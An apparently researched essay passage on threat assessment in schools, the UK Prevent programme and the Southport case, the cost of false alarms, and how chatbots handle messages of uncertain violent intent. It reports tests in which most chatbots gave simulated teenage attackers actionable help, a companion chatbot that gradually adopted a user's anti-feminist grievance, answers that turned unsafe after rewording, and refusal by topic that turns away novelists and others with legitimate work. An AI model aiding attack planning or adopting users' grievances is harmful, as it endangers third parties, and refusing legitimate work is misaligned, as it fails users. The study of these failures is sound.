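| Moved to an alternative school | 4% | 20% |

These large differences remained after the researchers adjusted for the severity of the threat and for the pupil's sex, race and school level. Among the trained schools, those that followed the model more closely used more counselling and fewer long suspensions. The benefits did not differ significantly between Black and White pupils, although only 48 White pupils took part.

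The training had told staff to do these things, so the trial mainly shows that they followed it. That still matters for pupils, because suspension is associated with worse behaviour and a higher risk of dropping out. Independent trials are desirable because Cornell developed the model and has a financial interest in the training. A later project planned a randomised trial of online training but could not recruit enough schools, according to *Student Threat Assessment*.

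The trial could not show whether the threat assessment model prevents violence. Only seven of the 201 pupils carried out their threat, so the researchers did not compare the two groups on this outcome. School shootings are too rare for such a trial to measure an effect on them. Cornell calculates that with 22 school shooting homicides among 130,000 American schools in 2024, an average school can expect one every 5,909 years. The chance of even one in 40 schools in a year is below 1%. If researchers followed 1,000 untrained schools for ten years, they would expect fewer than two, so finding none in a comparison group of trained schools would be weak evidence that the training worked.

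### How many threats pupils carried out

Virginia has since required threat assessment teams in all its public schools, and Florida followed after the 2018 shooting in Parkland. Cornell and Maeng collected 1,865 Virginia cases of threats to others from the 2014–15 school year. In 97% of them, nobody knew of any attempt to carry out the threat. Staff stopped 49 attempts, and pupils carried out 13 threats, mostly in fights. One pupil stabbed another with a pen. Each school could report only its most serious case, its least serious and its three most recent, so the sample was not random.

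Florida's data are larger and less reassuring. *Statewide Implementation of School Threat Assessment in Florida* (Maeng, 2024) covers 23,135 cases from 2021–22, or nearly one for every 100 pupils. Schools recorded the outcome in 14,365 of them. Pupils carried out 5.9% of these threats, and 33 cases ended in a serious injury.

| The team's classification | Cases | Carried out |
|---|---|---|
| No threat | 2,957 | 2.2% |
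| Transient | 8,667 | 3.6% |
| Serious substantive | 2,026 | 18.6% |
| Very serious substantive | 695 | 12.5% |

Maeng calls the teams' judgements "highly accurate, but not perfect", though the counts can be read more strictly. An attack followed in 17% of the cases classified as substantive and 3% of the others. As a predictor of attack, the classification had a sensitivity of 55%, so the teams had seen no serious threat in nearly half of the cases in which pupils carried out their threats. Its likelihood ratio was about 3.3, close to that of the mediocre instrument Mossman imagined for psychiatric inpatients.

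That reading is too harsh in one way, because teams stepped in when they judged a threat substantive, and some of the apparent false alarms may have been attacks they prevented. Their intervention could also explain why pupils carried out very serious threats less often than serious ones, though it is also easier to start a fight than to stab someone. Most of the attacks were ordinary school fights, so the figures provide very little evidence about shootings.

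*Student attacks following a school threat assessment* (2026), the newest analysis, found a higher rate, with 10.9% of 14,126 Florida cases ending in an attack, including about a third of the substantive threats. The rates probably differ because the studies define an attack differently. Adding thwarted attempts to Maeng's figures also brings the share for substantive threats to about a third.

Schools punished fewer pupils than critics of threat assessment had feared, but still many. In Florida, 26% of assessed pupils were suspended out of school, about 2% were expelled and 0.7% were arrested, while 90% stayed at their school. In Virginia, 43% were suspended out of school, 1% were expelled and 1% were arrested. Virginia schools that used Cornell's model suspended and arrested fewer pupils than similar schools with a looser approach. But those schools had chosen the model, and may already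 have been more lenient.

Maeng acknowledges that there is no comparison group, because Florida requires every school to assess threats. Nobody can therefore say how many pupils would have attacked without these assessments.

### The steps a chat provider cannot take

An AI company can receive a report, if software counts as the reporter, and sort cases by urgency, but it has few options after that.

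The company cannot interview Tom as an assessor would. The chatbot can ask him what he meant, but he can close the window, and no trained person sees his face, his flat or how he reacts to a follow-up question. The company also cannot check his answers with his brother, his doctor or his former employer, and it learns about weapons and protective factors only if he mentions them.

The company also cannot carry out a plan for Tom. It can suggest a helpline, but it cannot arrange legal advice, move Ruth to another office or make sure someone calls on Friday evening. It can reassess him only if he comes back to the same account.

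A company that tries to follow Cornell's model therefore lacks something essential for four of the five steps, and it already fails at the first. If Ben had typed that he was going to kill Caleb, a reviewer would see the same sentence whether Ben was talking about a video game, sulking over basketball or carrying a gun. The versions differ in what the witnesses and the school's police officer knew.

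## What false alarms cost, and how costs set the threshold for acting

A reviewer who can't tell which Ben typed the sentence still has to decide what to do about it. How sure the reviewer needs to be depends on how much harm each mistake would do. Searching a harmless boy's bag does him far less harm than arresting him, so an arrest needs much better evidence.

The harm from a missed attack is easy to see because trials and public inquiries follow. False alarms affect far more people, most of them slightly and a few severely, but institutions rarely add up the harm.

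### Ten thousand referrals to Prevent

Prevent is the British government's programme to stop people from becoming terrorists or supporting terrorism. Schools, hospitals, councils and prisons have a legal duty to look out for people at risk, and anyone can refer someone to the police. Specialist officers assess each referral and pass the suitable ones to a Channel panel, a local group of officials from the police, health, education and social services. The panel can adopt the case and offer support such as mentoring, which the person may refuse.

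The programme received a record 10,293 referrals for 9,957 people in the year to September 2025, according to STV News' *Nearly 10,000 people referred to UK anti-terror programme in decade high*. ASIS International's *UK Extremism Intervention Program Saw Record Referrals in 2025* covers the later stages of the process.

| Stage | Cases | Share of referrals |
|---|---|---|
| Referred | 10,293 | 100% |
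| Discussed by a Channel panel | 2,159 | 21% |
| Adopted by the panel | 1,810 | 18% |
| Person agreed to support | about 1,000 | about 10% |

The 18% is Prevent's adoption rate, not its precision. A panel adopts a case because it thinks the person is at risk of being drawn into terrorism, and most of the 1,810 people whose cases were adopted would probably never have attacked anyone. Some of the other 8,483 referrals concerned people who needed a different kind of help, and officers closed at least one earlier referral of someone who later committed murder. The adoption rate also rose from 11% to 18% in one year, which is hard to explain by a change in the people referred.

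Rachel de Souza, the Children's Commissioner for England, obtained unpublished data on the 4,715 referrals of children to Prevent in the year to March 2025. Her report, *Children referred to the Prevent programme* (2026), shows that 79% closed without going any further. Almost 60% of the referrals came from education, and at least 65% of those went back to education when the case closed. Schools that had asked for help because a pupil frightened staff often got the same pupil back, which de Souza calls "a merry-go-round of referral and inaction".

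Autistic people are heavily over-represented, making up 18% of everyone referred, according to ASIS International, while an estimated 3% of school-aged children are autistic. The Children's Commissioner suggests that teachers may misread autistic behaviour, or that autistic children may be more easily drawn to extremist material. The data are too incomplete to test either explanation, because 60% of children's referrals include no information about mental health or neurodevelopmental conditions.

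When Prevent began in 2003, it focused only on Islamist terrorism (Anderson, 2025, *Lessons for Prevent*), and critics have long accused it of treating Muslims as suspects. Officials record ethnicity in only about half of cases, so the published figures are a poor basis for judging whether false alarms affect some groups more than others.

The Home Office's *Prevent Programme Factsheet* (2026) says that a referral is a safeguarding measure and creates no criminal record. It does create a police record. Freedom of information requests by the Open Rights Group, a British campaign group, showed that a national database holds every referral, including those that never reach a panel, for at least six years and potentially for 100. A closed referral about a 13-year-old will therefore still be on file when he is 19 and applying for jobs. Rights & Security International, another campaign group, objects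 that police can use phone location records and downloaded phone data against people referred to Prevent, though this does not show how often police do so.

False alarms also take up time that assessors need for real cases. The National Audit Office's *Reducing Radicalisation* (2026) found that panels now discuss more borderline cases, which raises the risk that areas will decide similar cases differently. The 159 panels each discuss an average of about 14 cases a year, but police officers first have to assess all 10,293 referrals.

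### Pupils under assessment and under surveillance

In American schools, the evidence on fairness depends on which stage of threat assessment researchers examine. *Racial/Ethnic Parity in Disciplinary Consequences Using Student Threat Assessment* (Cornell, Maeng and colleagues, 2018) studied more than 1,800 Virginia pupils who had been through a threat assessment and found no significant differences between Black, Hispanic and white pupils in suspensions, school transfers or legal action. This is encouraging about what schools do after an assessment, but it does not show whether staff are quicker to assess some pupils than others.

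In 2019, Searchlight New Mexico, a non-profit newsroom, examined that earlier stage in Albuquerque. More than half of the district's threat assessments involved pupils in special education, who were fewer than one in five of its pupils. Black pupils were over-represented too. Some pupils receive special education because of emotional or behavioural difficulties, so they may well make more threats. Disability advocates suspect that schools use threat assessments to get around American legal limits on how long they can exclude a pupil for behaviour caused by a disability. Both explanations could be true, and counts of assessments can't show how much each contributes.

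Many American schools also pay companies such as Gaggle to scan what pupils write on school accounts. Gaggle's software and staff look for signs of self-harm, violence and bullying, then alert the school. In 2025, Sharon Lurye of the Associated Press obtained ten months of records from Lawrence, Kansas, where Gaggle had flagged more than 1,200 incidents. School officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be non-issues, and more than 200 of these came from homework. About a third of the alerts were correct, which is a high share because pupils in distress are far more common than pupils planning an attack.

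Most of these false alarms probably led to nothing worse than an awkward conversation for the pupil, but a few had much more serious consequences. Lurye describes a 13-year-old girl in Tennessee whose friends had teased her about her tan and called her Mexican. She replied with a tasteless joke about killing Mexicans, and the software flagged it. Police arrested her that morning. She was strip-searched and spent the night in a cell, and a court later ordered eight weeks of house arrest. The adults' response turned a minor software error into a serious harm. Gaggle's chief executive said the school should have treated the incident as a teachable moment.

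Alerts have also helped school staff identify pupils at imminent risk of suicide whom they would otherwise have missed, staff told Ayer and colleagues (2023), who studied such software for the research organisation RAND. Beyond such accounts, the researchers found little evidence on how accurate the programs are or whether they save lives. In Polk County, Florida, nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years led to 72 involuntary hospital examinations, according to Lurye. Such outcomes are hard to classify as help or harm, because an examination could rescue a suicidal teenager or put one who was exaggerating through a traumatic day in a locked ward.

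### What people stop saying

People who expect someone to read their words may write less, or look for help elsewhere. Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, examined traffic to 48 terrorism-related Wikipedia articles. Visits dropped sharply after June 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American internet surveillance. Almost all of those readers must have been harmless. News events also affect traffic to such pages, so fear may not explain the whole drop.

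In an experiment by Ford and colleagues (1997), teenagers listened to a recording of a medical visit in which the doctor either promised confidentiality or didn't mention it. The promise raised the share willing to discuss sensitive matters from 39% to about 47%, and the share willing to come back from 53% to 67%. These were stated intentions, but the effect is large enough to matter if we want troubled people to talk. If an angry man stays silent because he fears a police visit, he loses a chance to calm down, and the people around him miss a warning.

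The same fear can keep families from reporting what they know. Before the Southport attack of 2024, the attacker's parents learned that he was collecting weapons and still meant to attack someone. The Southport Inquiry (2026) concluded that they didn't tell the authorities because they did not want him taken into care or custody. The inquiry reasonably holds them morally responsible for this. But relatives are among an assessor's best sources of information, and a system known for harsh responses gives them a reason to stay quiet.

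A badly handled intervention may also deepen the grievance behind a threat. The Southport attacker's school excluded him in October 2019 for carrying a knife. In December he went back with a knife and a hockey stick, intending to kill a pupil he accused of bullying him. The exclusion didn't create the danger, since he had brought knives to school before, and the school could hardly have ignored the weapon. But removing him from the building didn't resolve his grudge. This is one reason Cornell's model for schools pairs discipline with an attempt to settle the conflict.

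### The attacker whom Prevent turned away three times

On 29 July 2024, a 17-year-old attacked a children's dance class in Southport, in north-west England. He killed three girls, aged six, seven and nine, and injured others. Teachers had referred him to Prevent three times when he was 13 and 14. The Home Office's *Prevent learning review* (2025) sets out what happened to each referral.

| Date | What the school reported | Why officers closed the case |
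|---|---|---|
| December 2019 | A knife at his previous school, searches for school shootings, a request for a picture of a severed head | Very vulnerable, but no terrorism concern, and other agencies were already involved |
| February 2021 | Social media posts that made a fellow pupil think he was being radicalised | The posts were not relevant to terrorism |
| April 2021 | A search about a London bomb, and a strong interest in the Israeli–Palestinian conflict, MI5 and the IRA | No terrorism concern, and other services were meeting his needs |

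Officers visited him after the first referral and accepted his explanations. They decided the second and third from the referral forms alone.

The first Prevent case was still open when he attacked a pupil at his old school. At a meeting six days later, a detective told the other agencies that the attacker had meant to finish the pupil off with the knife, and that a relative had mentioned a list of three targets. A Prevent officer attended that meeting, and Prevent closed the case on 31 January 2020.

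Officers knew about a weapon, named targets and an actual assault, which is more than the few ambiguous words from which intent usually has to be guessed. But they were deciding whether he might be drawn into terrorism, and they concluded that he would not be because he seemed to have no ideology. The Southport Inquiry found that Prevent should have sent him to a Channel panel on all three occasions. *The Prevent Counter-Terrorism Strategy After Southport* cites an earlier case, the 2021 murders in Plymouth, in which the killer was also judged not to be a terrorism risk because he had no clear ideology.

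In June 2019, six months before the first referral, the Home Office and the police had sent Prevent staff a letter about people with mixed or unclear ideologies. The letter expressly included people obsessed with mass violence and gave high school shootings as an example. The learning review found that officers had mostly followed procedure but that their judgements were at fault. Adding a category to the written criteria therefore does little if the people applying them still have the old question in mind.

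Other agencies did no better. Child protection services looked mainly at harm to the boy, and family support services at his parents' difficulties. The danger he posed to other people fell between their remits and Prevent's, and the inquiry found no agency that accepted the lead role. Several agencies explained away his violence as a result of his autism. The inquiry rejects any general link between autism and violence, but found that his autism increased the risk in his case. Schools may refer too many autistic children because they misread them, but here the diagnosis helped professionals dismiss a boy who was dangerous.

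They also lost track of what they had known. In March 2022, police found him on a bus with a knife, and he told them he had wanted to stab someone. The officers didn't know his history and took him for a boy having a bad mental health episode. The inquiry believes that if they had known it, they would have arrested him and probably searched his home, where they would have learned of the seeds he had bought to make ricin, a poison.

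He stands out more in hindsight than he did at the time. In the year to March 2025, 336 children were referred for a fascination with extreme violence or mass casualty attacks and no other ideology, and hardly any of them will kill. Repeat referrals are a more useful sign because they are rarer. The Children's Commissioner counted only 187 children with three or more referrals over ten years, or about 19 a year. Taking a careful second look at each of them would take little work, even if all but one turned out to be harmless.

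The government has since moved in that direction. The Home Office's *Letter from Home Secretary to Timothy Jacques* (2026) says the department has tightened the rules for closing repeat referrals and set up a taskforce on people fixated on violence. Anderson, who reviewed Prevent for the government, recommended that the programme keep accepting such people. But panels still adopt only 7% of cases with no identified ideology. Some of the recent surge in referrals is also a reaction to Southport. Publicity about a missed case leads teachers to report more pupils, which leaves officers less time for each one and may make another missed case more likely.

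### From costs to a threshold

The trade-off between misses and false alarms can be written as a formula. Let p be the probability that a person is a real case. Let B be the benefit of acting on a real case, and C the cost of acting on a harmless one, both compared with doing nothing. Acting brings an expected benefit of p × B and an expected cost of (1 − p) × C, so it is worthwhile when

p × B > (1 − p) × C

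Adding p × C to both sides gives p × (B + C) > C, and therefore

p > C / (B + C)

Equivalently, acting is justified when the odds that the case is real exceed C / B. If a false alarm does a hundredth as much harm as a correct intervention does good, any odds above 1 to 100 are enough.

B is smaller than the harm of an attack, because interventions often fail. Anderson also examined the case of Ali Harbi Ali, who murdered the MP David Amess in 2021. His school had referred him to Prevent in 2014, and a Channel panel had adopted his case, so the system identified him correctly. He then hid his beliefs at his first meeting with a mentor, and the further meetings police had commissioned never took place. Anderson thinks even a well-run programme might not have prevented a murder seven years later. B should therefore be the harm of an attack multiplied by the chance that the response prevents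 it, plus any other good it does. That chance is unknown for Prevent, because the National Audit Office found evidence that the programme helps the people it supports but could not establish whether it reduces terrorism.

### A careful answer, a human review and a police visit

The numbers below are invented. One unit is the annoyance a harmless user feels when a chatbot asks what they meant instead of answering. Preventing an attack is worth a million units.

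| Response | Chance of preventing the attack | B | C | Act if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful answer | 5% | 50,000 | 1 | about 1 in 50,000 |
| Human review | 20% | 200,000 | 10 | about 1 in 20,000 |
| Police visit | 50% | 500,000 | 10,000 | about 1 in 50 |

A review takes the reviewer's time, and the user loses privacy when a stranger reads the conversation. Its benefit depends on what the reviewer can do next. One option, a police visit, can frighten a family, start gossip among neighbours and occasionally go badly wrong.

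In the earlier example of a chatbot with 100 million users, one user in a million was planning an attack. At that probability, none of the three responses is justified, so the chatbot should answer an ordinary user normally. A flag from the classifier raises the probability to about 1 in 10,000, which justifies a careful answer and a human review. If the reviewer also keeps the flag, the probability rises to about 1 in 113, which is still too low to justify a police visit.

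The totals give the same answer. Visiting every remaining account would reach 89 planners and about 10,000 harmless people, with a benefit of 44.5 million units and a cost of 100 million. A visit would become worthwhile if the reviewer found signs of pathway behaviour they had not already seen, which would raise the odds to about 1 to 30, as in the earlier calculation.

A gentler response can justify acting, just as more evidence can. Suppose the police send two plain-clothes officers for a voluntary talk, as in Zurich, and a false alarm does 1,000 units of harm instead of 10,000. If the talk works equally well, the threshold falls to about 1 in 500, and the visit is justified at a probability of 1 in 113. An armed raid that does 100,000 units of harm to an innocent household would be justified only at a probability of about 1 in 6 or higher. A company's decision to report someone therefore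 depends partly on what the local police will do with the report, which the company may not know.

When several responses are possible, B and C should be measured against the next mildest one. If a careful answer already does some good, only the additional good from a human review should count. The threshold also assumes that handling one case doesn't affect the others. This is false for a small team, because time spent on a weak case is unavailable for a stronger one, so the threshold should rise as the queue gets longer.

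The thresholds look more exact than they are. The two figures compared in the police visit decision, 1 in 113 and 1 in 50, differ by a factor of about two, but the real base rate could differ from the invented one by a factor of a hundred. For a chatbot company, not knowing how many users are planning violence may matter more than disagreeing about how to value a false alarm.

### Who pays for a false alarm

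The person who decides whether to act usually bears little of C, the harm from a false alarm. When a teacher refers a pupil to Prevent, the pupil may be left with a police record. If a chatbot company reports a harmless user, the user has to deal with the police.

The decision maker does face consequences for a miss. After an attack, reporters, lawyers and legislators ask who knew, whereas a family upset by a needless visit seldom makes the news. An institution that protects itself will therefore tend to report people at a lower probability than the formula supports. We should also expect too little human review, and therefore too many reports, because the company pays the reviewers' wages while most of the benefit of a prevented attack goes to strangers. Publishing how many reports turned out to be unfounded would help counter the tendency to report at too low a probability, because the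 people who set the policy would see the harm to harmless people.

A single total for C can also hide unfairness. A thousand false alarms are less fair when they fall on autistic teenagers or one religious minority than when they are spread evenly over a population, even if each does the same harm. People in the affected group learn that the system is aimed at them, and they may stop asking it for help. An organisation can add that loss of trust to C, but it also has to count false alarms separately for each group to notice the disparity.

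### Putting lives and liberties on one scale

Many people will object that the table above is absurd because it measures a child's life in units of annoyance, which implies that enough annoyed users could outweigh a massacre. They will also object that it lets officials take away a harmless person's liberty whenever the total benefits outweigh the harms. In their view, a person who has done nothing wrong has a right not to be treated as a criminal, however much others would benefit.

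The objection is partly right. The formula can't determine which responses are acceptable in principle. A society can rule out detaining people because of a forecast, however accurate, without calculating anything. The formula is useful for choosing among the remaining responses.

But anyone who decides whether to act compares the two, at least implicitly. The maxim about ten guilty people and one innocent, which Livermore and his coauthors applied to confinement, sets C at ten times B, which gives a threshold of 10/11, or about 91%. Fewer than 2% of the people their imaginary test picked out were killers, so their conclusion follows.

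The formula is easier to defend when it is used in reverse, to work out what a given threshold implies, because nobody has to put a value on a life first. If a company reports every account that has a 1 in 113 chance of being a real case, it is acting as though the benefit of a correct report were at least 112 times the harm of a false one. People can then argue about whether that ratio is right, and their answer will probably depend on whether a false report leads to a quiet conversation on the doorstep or a night in a cell.

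## How a model should answer when intent is uncertain

A model has to reply to every message, including the great majority that nobody will ever flag. With the invented figures used earlier, a careful answer is worth giving when as few as one sender in 50,000 is planning an attack. A careful answer could be a flat refusal, a partial answer, or a full answer followed by a question, and there are four main ways to choose among them.

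### Refusing by topic

The simplest rule is to refuse any question on a list of subjects, such as bombs, poisons and school shootings. The model doesn't have to guess about the user, and it treats everyone alike. But the rule turns away the novelist, the history student and the woman who wants to know how her violent ex-husband might find her new address. It also lets through much of what a person planning an attack wants to know, because targeted violence often depends on ordinary facts, such as when an office closes, that no list of dangerous subjects would include.

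### Inferring what the user wants

A model can instead read the conversation, work out what the user is probably trying to do and answer accordingly. This catches questions that are worrying only when taken together. In a test by the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, Claude declined to tell a simulated user where to buy knives. It cited the user's earlier questions about revenge, past attacks and a particular school, according to Gizmodo's *AI Chatbots Are Mostly Helpful When Planning Public Acts of Violence*.

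The most likely explanation of almost any message is harmless, so a model that acts on the most likely intent will help nearly everyone who is planning harm. But if it acts on any suspicion at all, it will accuse many harmless people.

### Safe completion

Yuan and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) set out safe completion, in which the model gives more weight to how its answer could be misused than to why the user wants it. *OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes the aim as giving useful help where possible while withholding details that would enable misuse. A user who asks about a poison might learn its symptoms and when to call an ambulance, but not how to obtain it or give it to anyone. A crime writer and a poisoner would get the same answer, so the poisoner gains little by lying and the model doesn't accuse the writer of bad intent.

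Judging the safety of the answer works well when the information itself is dangerous. It works less well for targeted violence, where the information is often trivial. "The office closes at five" is harmless unless the reader plans to attack someone who is leaving the building. A model that judged only the answer would never withhold it. OpenAI also trains ChatGPT to recognise harmful intent from the surrounding conversation.

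Safe completion also has a cost for people who need the missing detail. A toxicologist gets the same partial answer as everyone else.

### One policy for everyone who might send the message

In a fourth approach, from Anthropic's constitution (the document that describes how Claude should behave), Claude should imagine everyone who might plausibly send the same message and choose the reply that is best across all of them, since it usually can't check who is writing. Its reply is in effect a policy, because a model gives much the same answer to everyone who types the same words.

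The earlier threshold formula needs one more term for this. Let p be the share of senders who are planning an attack, h the benefit of a full answer to a harmless sender, and H the harm of an attack. Let d be the amount by which the full answer raises the chance that a planner carries out the attack. A full answer is better than withholding it when

(1 − p) × h > p × d × H

Suppose that h is one unit and H is a million, as before. An office's closing time is posted on its front door, so sharing it might raise a planner's chances by only one in 10,000 (d = 0.0001). The model should then answer as long as the odds that a sender is planning an attack are below 1 to 100. For instructions that raise a planner's chances by one in ten (d = 0.1), the odds must be below 1 to 100,000. The policy can therefore allow help with easily found facts even when some senders are suspicious, and still rule out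 dangerous instructions when nearly all senders are harmless.

Nobody has good figures for d. Tech Against Terrorism (2026), an organisation that works against terrorist use of the internet, has logged over 30 publicly known cases of terrorism, extremism or mass violence in which someone used AI for practical help, and links them to more than 70 deaths. These cases show that d matters, but they don't establish how large it is, because some of those attackers would have found the same information elsewhere.

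A harder problem is deciding who belongs in the group. Many people ask when an office closes, but very few ask after three weeks of angry messages about someone who works there. The more of the conversation the model takes into account, the smaller the imagined group becomes, until choosing a policy for the group is much the same as inferring one user's intent. The model can still decline a request because too many people in that position would misuse the answer, without deciding that this user is one of them, and it can word the refusal to reflect that. Harmless people in the group will still be refused because of the others, and some of them, such as autistic teenagers with an intense interest in past attacks, will be refused often.

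The table compares the four approaches on two questions. The second comes from Tom, the dismissed supervisor who blames his manager, Ruth.

| Approach | A novelist asks how detectives catch poisoners | Tom asks when Ruth's office closes on Friday |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal by topic | Refuses | Answers |
| Inferred intent | Answers | Depends on how the model reads his earlier messages |
| Safe completion, judging the answer alone | Answers, without methods or doses | Answers |
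| One policy for all senders | Answers, without methods or doses | Answers if this is his first message, declines after his threats |

### When users say what the answer is for

Many users explain themselves by saying they are nurses, novelists or worried parents. Such claims are usually true because most people who ask are harmless, though the claims are easy to invent and so seem a poor reason to give a fuller answer.

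Suppose that one in 1,000 people who ask a certain question means harm, and that those who do are just as likely as the rest to say they are writing a novel. The claim then has a likelihood ratio of 1, so the model learns nothing about intent from it, although 999 of every 1,000 people who make it are harmless. The claim is evidence of harmless intent only to the extent that people who mean harm are less likely to make it. Some will be less likely to, since someone in a rage may not bother to lie. But if the claim reliably gets a fuller answer, people will learn to make it, and it will become less informative.

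A model has the most reason to believe users when the detail they ask for could do little harm. A nurse who asks which drugs are dangerous together needs the answer, and ignoring her explanation would penalise honest users while barely hindering the few liars, who could find the same information in a leaflet. This no longer holds when the detail could help someone kill many people, because then even one liar in a thousand is too many. A stated purpose can reasonably decide a borderline case, but it shouldn't persuade a model to provide anything that would be dangerous in the hands of even a small minority of users.

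A user's stated purpose also helps the model decide what to include in its answer. A thriller needs the poisoner's fear, the mistake and the detective's reasoning, but it rarely needs a method that works. If the model believes a user who says they are writing a thriller, and writes only what the story needs, a user who is lying gets a scene with little in it that would help them poison someone.

A model should give a stated harmful purpose more weight than a stated harmless one. People do joke and exaggerate, but hardly anyone has a practical reason to pretend to be planning violence. A later explanation also shouldn't automatically cancel an earlier statement. If a user says he wants to hurt his manager, and then says it was for a story after the model refuses, he is explaining himself when he has the most reason to make something up.

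### Matched versions of the same task

Uppaal and colleagues tested whether models respond to a user's intent or only to the wording of the prompt. In ordinary test sets, the malicious prompts may be more specific or technical than the benign ones, so a model that responds only to wording could seem to respond to intent. OpenSafeIntent instead has 115 sets of prompts, each with a benign, an ambiguous and a malicious version of the same task at the same level of detail. Each set also includes four rewordings of the ambiguous version, for 805 prompts in all. GPT-5.4 wrote the prompts, Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked them and four students reviewed the result.

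Claude Sonnet 4.6 also graded the answers. It scored helpfulness from 1 to 4 and the severity of any harm from 0 to 3. The researchers then rescaled helpfulness to between 0 and 1 and converted severity to either safe (1) or unsafe (0). An answer's *utility* is the product of these two converted scores, so an unsafe answer scores zero however helpful it is.

GPT-5.4 scored highest of the 20 models, with a mean utility of 0.56 across all three versions, and the average for all models was 0.42. These scores are better than they look, because a model that helped perfectly with the benign and ambiguous versions and flatly refused every malicious one would score only about 0.67. The ranking may be unreliable, since the two models that helped build the test came first and joint second.

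Models with similar average safety differed in consistency. GPT-5.4 and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B gave safe answers about equally often, but GPT-5.4 was more often safe on all three versions of a task. Models were most consistent on physical violence and harassment, and least consistent on hazardous substances and on privacy, which covers tracking and identifying people. The inconsistency on privacy is worrying for targeted violence, because someone looking for a victim may ask about an address without ever mentioning a weapon.

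Small changes in wording often changed whether the answer was safe. On average, all five wordings of an ambiguous request got safe answers in 53% of sets, all five got unsafe answers in 21%, and the other 26% got a mix. A user who tried every wording would therefore have got at least one unsafe answer in 47% of sets. Anyone deciding how a model should answer a message has to allow for rewording, because the people most determined to get an answer are also the most likely to ask again.

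The most practical finding concerns what a model does with an ambiguous request when it doesn't simply refuse, which it very rarely did:

| Type of answer | Share of answers | Share judged unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Stays on the question but keeps to generalities | 22% | 58% |
| Turns the request into a safer task and answers that in detail | More than half | 19% |
| Answers the question directly | 22% | 52% |

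Vague answers were about as unsafe as direct ones. Uppaal and colleagues explain that a vague answer keeps the question's risky framing and can still reveal mechanisms and weak points. Suppose a user asks how strangers get into office buildings unnoticed. A vague answer that lists the usual weaknesses without giving instructions may be all an intruder needs. A reframed answer explains how a receptionist should check visitors in, which helps a worried office manager more and an intruder less.

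Nobody assigned these types of answer at random, so the models may have given vague answers to the most dangerous questions. The small difference between 58% and 52% therefore doesn't show that vagueness is worse than a direct answer. Both figures are far enough above 19% that reframing probably helps.

The researchers also took the ambiguous prompts that each model had answered unsafely and prompted the same model to describe an appropriate answer. GPT-5.4's descriptions often called for holding something back. If a model can identify the danger when prompted, a check on the draft before the user sees it might catch some of these failures.

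AI-written prompts may not resemble what people really type, and the grading was shaky on ambiguous prompts, where it mattered most. The software's harm ratings for those prompts differed from human raters' by an average of 0.78 points on the four-level scale, compared with 0.56 between one human and the others. Each test also used a single message, while most of what is worrying about Tom comes from his messages taken together.

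### Risk that builds from one chat to the next

The safety summaries OpenAI introduced in May 2026 are meant for users like him. These notes carry earlier warning signs into later chats, and ChatGPT can use one only if it bears on a serious safety concern. Psychiatrists and psychologists advised OpenAI on when to create a note, how much earlier conversation it should cover and how long the note should stay relevant. OpenAI also trained ChatGPT to respond to such context by calming the user, withholding details or suggesting something safer.

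OpenAI tested the changes on conversations written to imitate high-risk situations, and measured how often the model gave the intended safe reply.

| Test | Gain for harm to others | Gain for suicide and self-harm |
|---|---|---|
| Within one long conversation | 16% | 50% |
| Across several conversations (GPT-5.5 Instant) | 52% | 39% |

The company did not publish the rates it started from, so a gain of 52% could mean a rise from 20% to about 30%, or from 60% to 91%. Because no rate can rise above 100%, the model gave the safe reply in at most 66% of the harm-to-others tests across conversations before the change, and failed at least a third of them.

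OpenAI also didn't say how long it keeps the notes or how often the software writes one about a harmless person. In its internal tests, users had no meaningful preference between ordinary replies written with and without the notes. That is reassuring about people whose chats never raise concern, but less so about a novelist whose murder scene has produced a note that leaves out the novel. The notes averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but scored lower for accuracy, and an omission like this could make the model answer her more cautiously for as long as OpenAI keeps the note. A good note would also record the innocent explanations, as a threat assessor's file does.

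The model's position can also drift in a long conversation. Tech and Social Cohesion's *Inside the Chatbot Extremism Loop* describes an example from *Radicalisation in Closed Loops* (2026), a study by ISD, a research institute that works on extremism. Nomi, a companion chatbot, was discussing the harm that feminism had supposedly done to men. It gradually conceded points and, after ten exchanges, said it would no longer defend feminism. Remembering earlier warning signs is of limited use if the model has since adopted the user's grievance.

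### Tests with simulated attackers and aggrieved users

CCDH ran its test with CNN in November and December 2025. According to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*, the researchers opened accounts as 13-year-old boys and tested ten popular chatbots on 18 scenarios, including school shootings, assassinations and attacks on synagogues. Each scenario began with two messages that suggested the user was considering violence, followed by two that asked for help. The test produced 720 responses, 72 per chatbot.

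The researchers sorted the responses into those that gave actionable information, those that tried to and failed, and outright refusals. They separately counted discouragement, which required a chatbot to recognise the violent intent, warn the user about the consequences and urge them to stop, according to Security Magazine's *8 in 10 AI Chatbots Likely to Help Plan Attacks, Hate Crimes* (2026).

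| Chatbot | Gave actionable help | Refused | Discouraged violence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 100% | 0% | – |
| Meta AI | 97% | 0% | – |
| Snapchat My AI | – | 54% | – |
| Claude | – | 68% | 76% |
| Average of all ten | about 75% | – | 12% |

Claude discouraged violence more often than it refused, so some of its replies must have discouraged violence without refusing. Other chatbots also urged users not to go ahead, then gave them what they had asked for. A warning does little to make an answer careful if the answer still supplies the information.

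These results are bad enough to matter, but they measure only one kind of error. All the simulated users meant harm, so a chatbot that refused every message would have had a perfect refusal rate. To find out whether Claude refused for good reasons, CCDH would have had to send the same final questions after harmless openings, as in OpenSafeIntent's matched sets. The cues were also stronger than those in many real cases. And the three groups don't distinguish a campus map that anyone can find from advice on weapons, which differ greatly in how much they would help an attacker.

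The numbers for individual chatbots are rough too. With 72 responses, Claude's true refusal rate could be anywhere from about 57% to 79%, even if each response were independent of the others. Google and OpenAI told reporters that they had since introduced new models, but these may not be better in every area. *Online Harms AI Audit* (Steel, Owen and Bridgman, 2026) found that one update to Google's Gemini left its overall failure rate roughly unchanged, while the rate rose for some harms and fell for others.

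The Elevate benchmark covers an earlier stage, when someone has a grievance but perhaps no plan. The Christchurch Call Foundation, which grew out of the response to the 2019 mosque shootings in New Zealand, developed it with Digital Public Square. Windeler and Rice explain how it works in *Can AI Chatbots Safely Navigate Conversations Involving Radicalization to Violence?*. The designers write opening messages based on open-source research into extremism. A panel, including people who help others leave extremist movements, checks that the messages are realistic. A simulated user then holds a long conversation with the chatbot, and judges score the chatbot's replies against a rubric.

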